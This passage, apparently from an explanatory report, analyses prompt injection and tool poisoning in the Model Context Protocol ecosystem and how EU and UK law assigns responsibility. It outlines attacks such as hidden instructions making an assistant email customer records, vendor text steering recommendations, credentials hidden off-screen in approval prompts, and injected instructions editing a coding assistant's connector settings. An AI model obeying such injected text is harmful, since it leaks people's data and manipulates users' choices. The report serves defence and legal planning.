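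The vendor can also be a victim. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) describes a registry that may leak server owners' access tokens, which would let attackers put malicious content into harmless servers. Checking the vendor's reputation wouldn't reveal this. The registry should answer for the leak, and the vendor should be responsible for noticing changes to its own product and warning its customers.

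A tool that is neither malicious nor compromised can still pass on a stranger's text. Suppose the email connector reads replies as well as sends messages, and a reply contains an instruction to forward customer records. The vendor has roughly the same duty as a hotel has for its brochure, which is to mark outsiders' words and flag hidden text, though it is reasonable to expect more from a company that sells connections to AI systems. The software firm then has to treat the marked text as untrusted.

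### Tools that favour their own maker

A vendor can also steer the assistant towards its own products without stealing anything. Rui Wang and colleagues tested this in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (October 2026). An AI assistant had to help a user choose among three options, in tasks that included travel and consumer purchases, and it could look up the user's needs and preferences. The provider of one option could add instructions to the text about that option, but couldn't see the user's data, alter the facts about any option or change the assistant's permissions.

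The instructions were to keep the provider's option at the centre of the comparison, connect it with the assistant's information about the user, and offer help with the next steps. The provider didn't need to know anything about the user, because the assistant supplied the personal details.

The researchers used 24 kinds of task, two user profiles for each and three levels of difficulty, which makes 144 cases. They ran every case with neutral text and with the injected instructions, in three experimental environments. GPT-5 was the assistant, and six models each simulated the user in turn. The table gives the average share of cases in which the simulated user chose the provider's option.

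| Environment | Neutral text | Injected instructions | Gain in points, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% | 77.4 |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% | 47.0 |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% | 33.7 |

Much of the attack's effect came from personal details. In PARE, with GPT-5 also simulating the user, an instruction simply to favour the option led to acceptance in 43.8% of cases. Adding the instruction to connect the option with the user's circumstances raised acceptance to 79.9%, while adding only the offers of help instead lowered it to 34.0%. Under the full attack, simulated users chose one of the other two options in 1.4% of cases, down from 24.3%.

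These percentages don't predict how real customers would behave, because the users were simulated, the tasks were invented, and every promoted option met the user's basic requirements. The researchers also didn't test defenses, and GPT-5 is an older model. But the gain appeared in all 18 combinations of environment and simulated user, which is fairly convincing evidence for the direction of the effect in this setup.

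The limits that would have stopped the leak of customer records do little here, because the assistant reads only data it is allowed to read, makes no forbidden tool call, and leaves the final decision to the guest. The vendor should therefore answer first, since it wrote the text and knows its purpose.

The software firm can still test whether a connector steers the model's recommendations. Suppose the travel company adds a restaurant-booking connector. The firm could run the same requests twice, once with everything the connector returns and once with only the prices, locations and opening hours. If the vendor's preferred restaurants make up 30% of recommendations with the facts alone and 70% with the vendor's text included, someone should review that text. The firm can't ban all instructions, because a tool's description has to tell the model when to use it, as in "Use this to book a table."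 But an instruction like "recommend these restaurants first" promotes the vendor.

### What the protocol requires of each party

The Model Context Protocol calls the whole application the "host". Its overview gives words such as MUST and SHOULD their formal meaning only when they are in capital letters. MUST is a requirement, and SHOULD allows exceptions for good reason. The table combines the overview with the specification's page on tools.

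| Duty | Who has it | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Check tool inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls, sanitize outputs | Server | MUST |
| Treat tool annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Client | MUST |
| Announce changes to the tool list, if the server supports notices | Server | SHOULD |
| Show inputs to the user, validate results before the model receives them, log tool use | Client | SHOULD |
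| Keep a person able to refuse tool calls | Application | SHOULD |
| Obtain explicit consent before using any tool | Host | "must", in lower case |
| Understand a tool before authorizing it | User | "should", in lower case |

The consent rule in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is weaker than it looks, because the "must" in "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool" isn't in capitals, and the protocol's page on tools has only a SHOULD for human approval. A contract that merely requires "compliance with MCP" could let the software firm leave out approvals if it had a plausible reason. Parties that want approvals should specify them in the contract.

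The rule on untrusted text has a similar gap. Its capitalized MUST applies to annotations, which are optional labels that describe how a tool behaves. It doesn't mention the tool's free-text description, although that is an obvious place for an attacker to put instructions. The overview covers descriptions of tool behaviour more broadly, but only with a lower-case "should". In a March blog post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) team calls the treatment of annotations a compromise that leaves each client to decide how much weight to give them. The two specification pages also don't define a "trusted" server, so the software firm and the travel company have to agree on who decides whether a server is trusted.

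"Sanitize" is undefined too. A vendor could consider a result sanitized after removing computer code, even if the result still contains a plain English instruction for the model to send an email. The software firm is safest if it assumes that the vendor has removed nothing.

The protocol's idea of a user suits someone who installs connectors on their own computer, but not a guest who asks about parking, never chose the email connector and has no way to judge it. The travel company could judge it but has no role in the protocol. A sensible arrangement would have the company consent to the connection and the guest approve only actions a guest can understand, such as sending an itinerary to a named person. According to the overview, MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", so enforcement depends on the people who build and configure the applications.

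### What client applications check

Many companies use third-party clients, and CoSAI's matrix assigns tool-calling prompts on a platform to the agent-framework provider. It therefore matters whether the makers of these clients and frameworks inspect tool descriptions. Researchers at the New York Institute of Technology examined this question in two studies published in March 2026.

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven clients against four kinds of tool poisoning. It used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in every client except Gemini CLI, so that differences in the results would mostly come from the clients. Five of the seven had no static validation, meaning they didn't check a tool's description for suspicious content before passing it on.

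Approval screens also failed to show people what they were approving. Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every detail of a tool call, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values. One attack exploited this with a parameter called "sidenote", which carried stolen credentials outside the visible part of the box. A user who clicked "Approve" had technically agreed to send them, but the client's maker shouldn't be able to use that click as a defense, because its own screen hid the credentials.

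Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Their tests show that the client matters, but they used nearly the same model throughout, so they couldn't compare the two effects. They also cite an earlier benchmark, MCPTox, in which attacks on 20 AI agents succeeded up to 72.8% of the time, so a buyer has reason to examine both the client and the model.

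The second study, by Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, looked at Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Cursor, Cline, Continue, Gemini CLI and Langflow. The researchers first rated each one's risk from published reports:

- Cline was high.
- Cursor and Continue were medium to high.
- Gemini CLI was medium.
- Claude Desktop and Claude Code were low to medium.
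- Langflow, which lets people assemble their own applications, ranged from low to high.

Researchers planted malicious text, intercepted the resulting tool calls and compared six protections, including checks on descriptions, user warnings and audit logs. Claude Desktop had strong guardrails, but its sideways scrolling was a specific weakness that a good overall rating can conceal. Cursor was highly susceptible to poisoned tools that affected other tools, to hidden parameters and to unauthorized calls.

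The second study also describes MCPoison, an earlier flaw in Cursor that let a poisoned connector configuration keep running commands after the user had approved it once. Approval should therefore lapse when the approved item changes.

Most of these clients are tools for programmers, and their makers update them often, so a buyer can't judge how safe a current version is from these results. But the results are good evidence that a buyer shouldn't assume a client checks tool descriptions. The software firm should ask for a demonstration with a poisoned description if it uses somebody else's client, and is responsible for the check itself if it wrote its own.

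### The dispute over OX Security's findings

In April 2026, a dispute broke out over a different part of the protocol, the official software that starts connectors. When a developer runs a connector on the same machine as the application, this software starts it with a command the developer supplies. The application and the connector then exchange text through a channel called STDIO, short for standard input and output.

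The security company OX Security found that this software runs whatever command it receives. If the command doesn't start a connector, the software returns an error, but only after running it. An application that lets outsiders fill in the command therefore lets them run programs on its machine, including ones that delete files or copy a database. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a "critical, systemic vulnerability" in official software for every supported programming language.

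OX counted more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. These numbers probably overstate the danger, because a download is harmful only if an outsider can supply or change the command. OX's stronger evidence is that it ran commands on six live platforms. It also sent software makers more than 30 reports, which had led to ten CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of security flaws) by the time of publication.

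OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes four families of attack, and the company's main report adds a fifth, distribution through marketplaces. Only one of the five uses prompt injection.

| How the attacker gets a command to run | Example | Prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|
| Enters it on a settings screen | LangFlow | No |
| Gets around a list of allowed commands | Flowise, Upsonic | No |
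| Makes a coding assistant edit its own connector settings | Windsurf | Yes |
| Alters a network request to select a hidden STDIO option | Letta AI, DocsGPT | No |
| Publishes a malicious connector in a marketplace | Nine of 11 marketplaces | No |

In the Windsurf case, a user copies a prompt from an attacker's website, and the site gives Windsurf content that differs from what the user sees and includes an instruction to add a connector. Windsurf changes its settings file without showing the user the change, and the new entry runs the attacker's command. OX calls this a "zero-click" attack, although the victim has to copy the prompt first. Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot required at least one click before changing the file, and makers such as Cursor rejected OX's reports, arguing that the user had given permission.

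The other attacks don't require misleading a model, so a contract clause that covers only "prompt injection" would apply to Windsurf but not to most of what OX found.

In the marketplace test, OX tried to publish a proof-of-concept malicious connector, and nine of 11 marketplaces accepted it. A listing is therefore poor evidence that anyone has reviewed a tool, though the test doesn't show how many people would have installed the connector. In *AI Autopsy* (Muncaster, 2026), an OX researcher recommends GitHub's official registry, which doesn't allow unvetted uploads. Even a marketplace that scans for harmful code could miss a poisoned description, because the description may be ordinary English.

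The least-cost test gives a large marketplace a stronger duty to screen tools than any single customer has. A marketplace that does no screening should at least tell its users so.

Anthropic, which created the protocol, called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the design. OX says Anthropic considered the STDIO arrangement a secure default and held developers responsible for checking input. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that Anthropic's only apparent action was to update its security guidance, which now recommends caution with these connectors. Other software makers also rejected the findings. Some replied that their code only carries messages and that developers who use it are liable for the security of their own products.

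### One fix at the source or many in applications

Anthropic's argument is stronger than Amazon's comparison of prompt injection with SQL injection, because developers can fully prevent this flaw by never letting an outsider write the command. Software built to start other programs has to run commands, and it can't determine which ones a developer intended. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, told Muncaster that the flaw looked more like a failure by applications to check their input than a bug in the protocol.

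But developers, including some who knew about the danger, have repeatedly failed to apply the remedy. Flowise allowed only certain programs and removed special characters. OX bypassed this in one step because npx, one of the permitted programs, has an option that runs any other command. If 200 projects each wrote their own filter and 95% got it right, ten would still be open to attack. Curran argues that leaving the fix to thousands of separate integrations means the mistakes will persist for years.

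OX Security suggested two changes to the official software. The first would have developers list the permitted commands in advance and let users choose only from that list. This would stop outsiders from supplying their own commands, as long as the list specified each whole command and not just the program's name. It would also stop users from adding connectors the developer hadn't foreseen, and the ability to do so is the main attraction of some products.

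The second suggestion was a setting, with "unsafe" in its name, that developers must turn on before the software will run arbitrary commands. This takes very little effort and leaves developers free to configure the software. It also protects less, since the maker of a product that lets users add any connector would turn the setting on and still have to check the input. OX said a change at the source would have protected millions of users "instantly", but each project would first have had to install the new version.

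Neither change would necessarily have protected Windsurf's users. A coding assistant has to run connectors that its user chooses, so its maker would probably have turned the setting on. In this case, the better fix is in the client. A proposal published by the Model Context Protocol project would require clients that offer one-click installation to show the exact command, "without truncation", along with a warning. That would also deal with text hidden beyond the edge of an approval screen.

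On balance, the official software should block arbitrary commands by default and let developers who need them turn the protection off. This would help the many developers who never considered the question. A developer who turns the protection off should answer for the consequences. OX sells products that detect this flaw, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute, but its case for a safer default doesn't depend on its largest numbers.

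Anthropic may not be able to make such a change alone, because it donated the protocol's governance in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, according to IntuitionLabs. The software firm doesn't have to wait for Anthropic or the foundation. If its email connector runs on the vendor's servers, this particular flaw doesn't arise, and if the firm runs the connector itself, it can write the command into its code.

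### Questions to settle before connecting a tool

The software firm should review the vendor's tool description, because it can see the text in the form the model receives. It should use the travel company's credentials, in case the tool list differs between accounts, and look for any mention of other tools, unrelated data or preferred products. It can then store the approved version and block the tool automatically if the text changes. Alternatively, the firm can write its own description and show the model only that. New wording from the vendor then can't reach the prompt, but the firm's description may become wrong when the tool changes.

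The protocol's notice of a change goes from one program to another, so the contract should also require the vendor to tell a named person at the software firm before it changes a tool's description or the format of its results. The travel company needs to know when a tool gains a new ability, such as reading mail as well as sending it, because that changes which data is at risk.

**Whose credentials does the tool use?** If the connector sends everything through one account that the software firm uses for all its customers, a successful injection at the travel company could affect the others. Giving the travel company its own account, with permission only to send, limits the damage. The July changes listed by Model Context Protocol (2026) forbid a client to reuse credentials issued by one authorization server with another. This helps if somebody redirects the connector to an impostor, but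 it doesn't narrow credentials that were too broad from the start. Connectors that pass requests on to another company's service need particular care, because Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that attackers can exploit them as confused deputies to gain access without proper consent.

**Who can switch it off?** The software firm should be able to remove the tool from the assistant, and the travel company should be able to cancel the tool's credentials without waiting for the firm or the vendor. Asking the vendor to withdraw the tool may be slower, because clients can keep a copy of the tool list. In the specification's example, that copy stays valid for five minutes, and an assistant could send many emails in that time.

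## Duties that regulators place on each party

The travel company and the software firm can agree on who reviews a tool description and who can switch the tool off. They have less freedom over duties set by public law. A company can pay somebody else to do the work, and its contract may let it recover some costs, but the regulator will usually still pursue the company the law names.

As of December 2026, the EU laws that matter most here do not mention prompt injection, so whether they cover it depends on how one reads their more general wording. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and postponed its main rules for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months, depending on the system.

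| Duty | Who has it | Applies from | Can a contract move it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection: secure personal data and report breaches | Companies that control or process the data | May 2018 | No, but it can assign the tasks |
| AI Act, Article 55: protect the most capable models | Model developers | 2 August 2025 | No |
| AI Act, Article 50: tell people they are dealing with AI | Mainly application developers | 2 August 2026 | No |
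| Cyber Resilience Act: report flaws that attackers are exploiting | Makers of connected products | 11 September 2026 | No |
| AI Act, Articles 15, 25 and 26: sensitive uses such as hiring | Developers, suppliers and deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Only after rebranding |
| Cyber Resilience Act: secure design and updates | Makers of connected products | 11 December 2027 | No |
| AI Act, Articles 15, 25 and 26: AI in regulated products | Developers, suppliers and deployers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2028 | Only after rebranding |
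| UK code of practice and ETSI standard | Developers, operators and data custodians | Voluntary | Yes |

### Roles under the AI Act

The AI Act gives most of its duties to providers and deployers. *Article 25*, a page in the Future of Life Institute's online guide to the Act, defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The German engineering association VDE quotes a definition of a deployer as a party that uses an AI system under its authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity.

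In the travel example, the software firm is the provider and the travel company is the deployer. The model developer is the provider of a "general-purpose AI model", a separate role with its own duties. The guest who asked about parking has no role, and neither does a hotel that only supplies a brochure.

The travel company would meet the definition of a provider if it hired the software firm to build a custom assistant and launched it under its own name, even if it wrote none of the code. Its status is less clear if it subscribes to a finished product and adds its logo, because the Act's specific rule on rebranding covers only high-risk systems.

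### Most customer-service assistants are not high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product that needs outside assessment, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is one of the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's credit. A system that answers questions about parking fits neither category. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a system whose intended purpose matches none of the uses in Annex III can't be high-risk under that annex.

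The software firm could lose this advantage through its marketing. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a product as high-risk if its maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the sales material promoted them. So a firm that advertises "one assistant for support, sales and hiring" may have a high-risk product even if no customer uses it for hiring. The guidelines are a draft and won't be binding even in their final form, but they are a good indication of what the Commission will expect.

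For an ordinary assistant, two duties remain. Providers must tell people that they are interacting with AI and add machine-readable marks to generated content, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. Systems already on sale before August 2026 had until 2 December to add the marks. Providers and deployers must also take measures to help their staff understand AI, although the amended text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

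Neither duty would have stopped the leak. Staff training could help an employee notice a strange address before approving an email, but the AI Act doesn't require the software firm to separate the hotel's brochure from the email tool in an ordinary assistant. Any such requirement would come mainly from data protection law.

### Security duties for high-risk systems

A résumé screener shows how the AI Act's high-risk rules would apply to injected text, since recruitment is on the Annex III list and some job applicants hide text in their files. Article 15, as reproduced on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures against inputs designed to make the model err. A hidden line that tells the model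 to approve a candidate fits both descriptions. Direct injection fits the first less neatly, because the user has permission to use the system, although not to change how it behaves.

Article 15 requires security measures to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", but doesn't require immunity to attack. This is close to a test of whether the provider omitted an available and affordable precaution. A provider that never checked for hidden text would struggle to defend that choice, because the detector that Zhang and colleagues built costs little to run.

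It is uncertain how much more a provider must do. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal problems and shortcomings in both Article 15 and the security rules for powerful models. Official technical standards would help, because a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. But the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one had appeared, on quality management, and that the rest were still in development.

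The duty also won't apply to systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A provider might make such a change by giving an old résumé screener the power to send rejection emails. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

The provider of a high-risk AI system is responsible for it even when it includes other companies' work, so the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* requires a written agreement between the provider and anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for the system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. For example, a screener's maker could ask the model developer for its indirect-injection test results, and a connector vendor for notice of changes to its tool descriptions. *Information Sharing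 and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, says the aim is to let providers that rely on outside suppliers comply fully.

This duty has a large gap because it exempts anyone who offers tools or components, other than general-purpose models, to the public under a free and open-source licence. Many MCP connectors are open source, so the screener's maker may have no right to help from the people who wrote them but still has to meet Article 15 for the whole system. An author of uploaded documents is also hard to class as a supplier of "tools, services, components, or processes", so the duty probably wouldn't require an agreement with a hotel.

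The Act already required these agreements, but the July amendments made breaches of this duty subject to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

**When a customer becomes the provider.** Suppose the travel company starts using its assistant to rank people who apply for jobs there. This new purpose turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, and Article 25 makes the travel company its provider. The software firm stops being the provider of that system, but it must give the travel company technical documents, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failure modes, including any known weakness to hidden instructions. The software firm can avoid this duty by clearly specifying in advance that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system.

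Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name on an existing high-risk system normally becomes its provider, but a contract can allocate the provider's obligations differently. The article makes no such exception for a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes the purpose of an ordinary one. A clause naming the software firm as "provider" of the travel company's hiring tool therefore probably wouldn't bind a regulator. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify how far the exception extends.

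Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, a deployer that controls the input data must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This is a rule about data quality. An employer could arguably comply without checking résumés for hidden instructions, because a résumé that contains one is still relevant to hiring.

The employer must also follow the provider's instructions for using the system, and this duty may matter more. If the instructions require employers to accept résumés only through an upload page that scans them, an employer that lets managers paste in files from email breaches Article 26. The provider can add to what the employer must do through its instructions, but it still has its duty under Article 15.

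Other parts of Article 26 limit the damage after an attack. The employer must monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The employer can hire a contractor to do the monitoring, but Article 26 doesn't let it transfer the duty.

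### The model developer's duties

Developers of the most capable models have had extra duties since August 2025. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, a law firm's copy of the text, they must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties address much larger harms than a leak from one travel company.

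The cybersecurity duty mainly covers theft of the model and unauthorised access to it. The Act's introductory text also mentions the circumvention of safety measures, which leaves some room to argue that the duty covers a model's resistance to injected instructions. Even then, Article 55 wouldn't make the model developer responsible for the permissions the software firm gave its assistant.

The Commission has begun to use the incident rules. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. If thousands of assistants built on one model leaked data through the same attack, the Commission could reasonably ask the model's developer similar questions.

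The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation among the duties of general-purpose model providers. Under Article 53, part of that documentation is for companies that build on the model and must help them understand its capabilities and limitations. The duty applies even if the finished product isn't high-risk, so the software firm can cite it when asking how well the model resists indirect injection. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless their models are among the most capable. The model developer can't use a contract to escape the duty, but the Act doesn't list injection test results among the information it must provide.

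### Data protection duties after a leak

The white sentence caused the assistant to email customers' records to a stranger, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not the assistant is high-risk. The law firm Bristows advises starting with the "controller", the party that decides why and how personal data is used. Here, the controller is the travel company. The software firm is normally a "processor", which handles data on the controller's behalf, and the cloud company is another processor, hired by the software firm.

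The roles of outside tools depend on what they do. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published guidance on AI agents in February 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026). The law firm Linklaters summarises how the guidance treats three kinds of service, which the travel assistant might use as follows:

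- A weather service that receives only the name of a city, and can't identify any user, is outside data protection law.
- The email connector handles personal data so that the assistant can do its job, so its vendor is typically a processor.
- An airline whose passenger register the assistant consults may be a separate controller.

The GDPR places no duties on a hotel for uploading a brochure that contains no personal data, even if the brochure carried the attack. The hotel does have duties under the GDPR if it also receives guests' details for its own bookings.

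**Securing the data.** Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost. The software firm therefore has its own duty and can't defend itself just by saying that the travel company never asked for limits. Article 25 requires the travel company to build data protection into its systems and, by default, to use only the data that each purpose needs. An assistant that can open 50,000 records to answer one guest's question is hard to reconcile with that default.

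Regulators have not accepted the unpredictability of agents as an excuse. The law firm Pearl Cohen reports that the Spanish guidance lists prompt injection among threats from unauthorised processing, so a controller can hardly claim it was unforeseeable. According to ECIJA's *AI agents and the processing of personal data*, the controller must assess how the agent works, which suppliers it uses and what security measures are in place. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, interprets the guidance as a sign that more autonomy doesn't reduce legal responsibility. It also notes that the Dutch authority warned in the same month about agents with broad access to systems.

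In a 2023 case about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that unauthorised access by outsiders isn't enough on its own to show that security was inadequate under Article 32. But the controller had to prove that its measures were appropriate. So the travel company would be in a much better position if it could produce the tests, access limits and approval rules it had in place before the leak.

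**Reporting the breach.** Sending personal data to somebody with no right to it is a personal data breach, even though the assistant's own email tool sent it. Under Article 33, the travel company must notify its data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The company must also tell the affected customers if the risk to them is high. The software firm must notify the travel company without undue delay.

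Suppose the software firm discovers the emails at 9 a.m. on Monday but tells the travel company at 9 a.m. on Wednesday. European data protection authorities treat a controller as aware once its processor has informed it, so the travel company normally has until 9 a.m. on Saturday to report the leak. The software firm may have broken the law by waiting two days. If the connector vendor discovers the leak instead, it will probably have to alert the software firm before anyone alerts the travel company, and each handover gives the stranger more time with the records.

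Not every injection triggers these rules. If the hotel's text only made the assistant recommend that hotel first, nobody disclosed, lost or altered personal data, so there was no breach to report. The travel company might still want to know about the manipulation, but it would need a contract to ensure that it was told.

The Commission has proposed amending the GDPR to lengthen the deadline for notifying breaches and raise the threshold for reporting them. The Parliament and the Council were still negotiating these changes in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, so companies should plan for the current 72-hour deadline.

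British companies have similar duties under the UK version of the GDPR. SCL, a UK society for technology law, reports in *ICO issues report on agentic AI* that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) lists the difficulty of identifying controllers and processors among the new risks of AI agents, but that organisations remain responsible for the agents they "develop, deploy or integrate". Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, notes that the ICO's report isn't formal guidance, but draws from it the advice to settle the roles at every layer and to allocate security and breach handling by contract.

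A controller and its processor must have such a contract, and it can divide the work in detail. For instance, the software firm might investigate the leak and draft the notice. The travel company must still ensure that the authority receives the notice on time, and neither company can sign away its duty to keep the data secure.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Data protection law applies only when personal data is involved. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act instead covers makers of "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Whether it covers the travel assistant depends on how customers receive it. A phone app is a product, and so are the servers that its maker designed for it and that it needs in order to work. An assistant that exists only as a chat window on a website is probably outside the Act. The same distinction applies between a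 connector that customers download and one that runs only on its vendor's servers.

The manufacturer is whoever puts the product on the market under its own name or trademark. If a software firm writes the app but a travel company publishes it under its own brand, the travel company is legally the manufacturer. Their contract can require the software firm to do the engineering and help with the reports, but it can't make that firm the manufacturer.

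Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting, including in products already on sale. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems broad enough to cover an app that follows instructions in a hotel's hidden text. After the leak, the publisher of a travel app might therefore have to report the flaw to one authority and the leak of personal data to another.

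From December 2027, manufacturers must also design products securely, handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period and check third-party components. The Act forbids selling a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, a rule that is hard to apply to prompt injection. David C points out that a language model can't reliably separate instructions from data. Because this weakness is publicly known, a strict reading of the Act would ban every product in which a model reads outside text.

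A more workable reading relies on the Act's definition of "exploitable", which covers a weakness that an adversary could effectively use under practical operating conditions. On that reading, the weakness is exploitable in an app that can open every record and write to any address, but hardly exploitable in an app limited to the current guest's booking and email address. No court has yet had to choose between these readings, so the maker of an app that reads outside documents would be wise to record why the app's limits are sufficient.

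The flaw that OX Security reported in the official MCP software is an easier case. A manufacturer whose product lets outsiders supply the command would be shipping a known vulnerability with a known remedy. It couldn't blame the component, because it has to check the components it uses.

The July amendments to the AI Act treat a high-risk system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if the Cyber Resilience Act covers it and it satisfies that law's conditions. Résumé-screening software that employers install could qualify, but a screener that exists only as a website probably couldn't, so its provider would have to show compliance in another way.

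### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, deals with this problem more directly than the EU laws do. It cites indirect prompt injection as one reason why AI needs its own security code. The standards body ETSI used the code as the basis for a technical specification, TS 104 223, and then for a European Standard, EN 304 223. Although EN 304 223 is a European Standard, following it doesn't give a company the AI Act's presumption of compliance.

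The code sets out 13 principles and states which groups each requirement applies to. The travel example fits its groups fairly well.

| Group in the code | In the travel example | Main expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Software firm and model developer | Design, test and document the system securely, and supply updates |
| System operators | Travel company | Deploy it securely, control its permissions and monitor it |
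| Data custodians | Travel company for its records; arguably the hotel for its brochure | Control who can use the data and protect its integrity |
| End-users | Guests and employees | Few duties; the other groups should inform and protect them |

The "data custodian" is the most useful of these roles because it covers anyone who controls the permissions or integrity of data that an AI system needs. A hotel that decides who may edit its brochure fits this description, although it has no role under the AI Act or, for the brochure, under the GDPR. The code assigns custodians far fewer tasks than developers and operators, so a travel company that relied on the code would still have to specify the check for hidden text.

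Developers and system operators share the duty most relevant to the leak. When an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, they should grant it only the permissions it needs and assess the risk of each. That duty would have covered both the record lookup and the email tool. But it isn't assigned to a single party, so the software firm and the travel company would still have to decide who sets each limit and who tests it.

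The code is voluntary, so the parties can decide how to divide its tasks and make them binding by contract. The travel company could require the software firm to follow the ETSI standard and hotels to meet the custodian's duties for the files they upload. Neither clause would release the travel company from its duties under the GDPR.

### Banks and insurers

Financial firms have less room to shift responsibility to their suppliers. If an insurer buys the software firm's assistant to answer questions about travel policies, Article 28 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) keeps the insurer fully responsible for its own legal obligations. DORA, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, also requires a written contract with certain security, audit and termination terms, so the insurer has to supervise the software firm.

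Regulators may also supervise suppliers directly. In Britain, a developer of AI agents might itself have to get permission to operate from the Financial Conduct Authority, which has cautioned developers about this, according to *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026). Before letting its assistant arrange insurance for customers as well as answer their questions, the software firm should find out whether it would need authorisation.

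## Who must compensate people who are harmed

Any fine the travel company pays for the leak goes to the state, not to the people whose records reached the stranger. Suppose the stranger phones one of them, a woman who has never used the assistant. Using her booking details, he pretends to work for the travel company and persuades her to pay €3,000 for a trip she has already paid for. She could sue him and whoever typed the white sentence, but only if she can find them. Otherwise she needs a claim against one of the companies.

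In the EU, her best claim is under data protection law, against the travel company and probably also the software firm. The EU's new product liability rules are stricter on companies but don't cover a leak alone. In the United States, she would most likely sue for negligence, but her prospects are less certain. No court in either place seems to have decided a compensation claim over prompt injection, so these predictions rest on general rules and on rulings about other AI failures.

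### Compensation for a leak in the EU

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, a person who suffers damage because a company infringed the regulation can claim compensation from the controller or the processor. The damage can be financial, like the €3,000, or distress. The woman would probably claim first from the travel company, which is the controller. She has to show that the infringement caused her loss, so she must link the stranger's call to this leak rather than another. The travel company has to prove that its security was appropriate.

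In the case about Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that the agency could not escape liability just because hackers had caused the leak. It had to prove that it was in no way responsible. A travel company that let its assistant open 50,000 records would struggle to prove this, whoever wrote the injected sentence. The Court also accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage, so customers the stranger never called may have claims too. They would have to prove that fear, because the Court held in another case that an infringement alone doesn't entitle anyone to compensation.

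As a processor, the software firm is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or disobeyed the controller's lawful instructions. Security is one of those duties, so the missing limits on lookups and email could make the firm liable. If both companies are liable, the woman can claim the full €3,000 from either one, and whichever pays can recover the other's share.

Article 82 helps the woman much less against the others in the chain. The model developer may never handle the records if the cloud company runs the model on its own machines, and the hotel's brochure contained no personal data. She could still sue the hotel under national negligence law, but she would have to prove that it carelessly let strangers edit the brochure and that this caused her loss.

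### Who counts as a manufacturer

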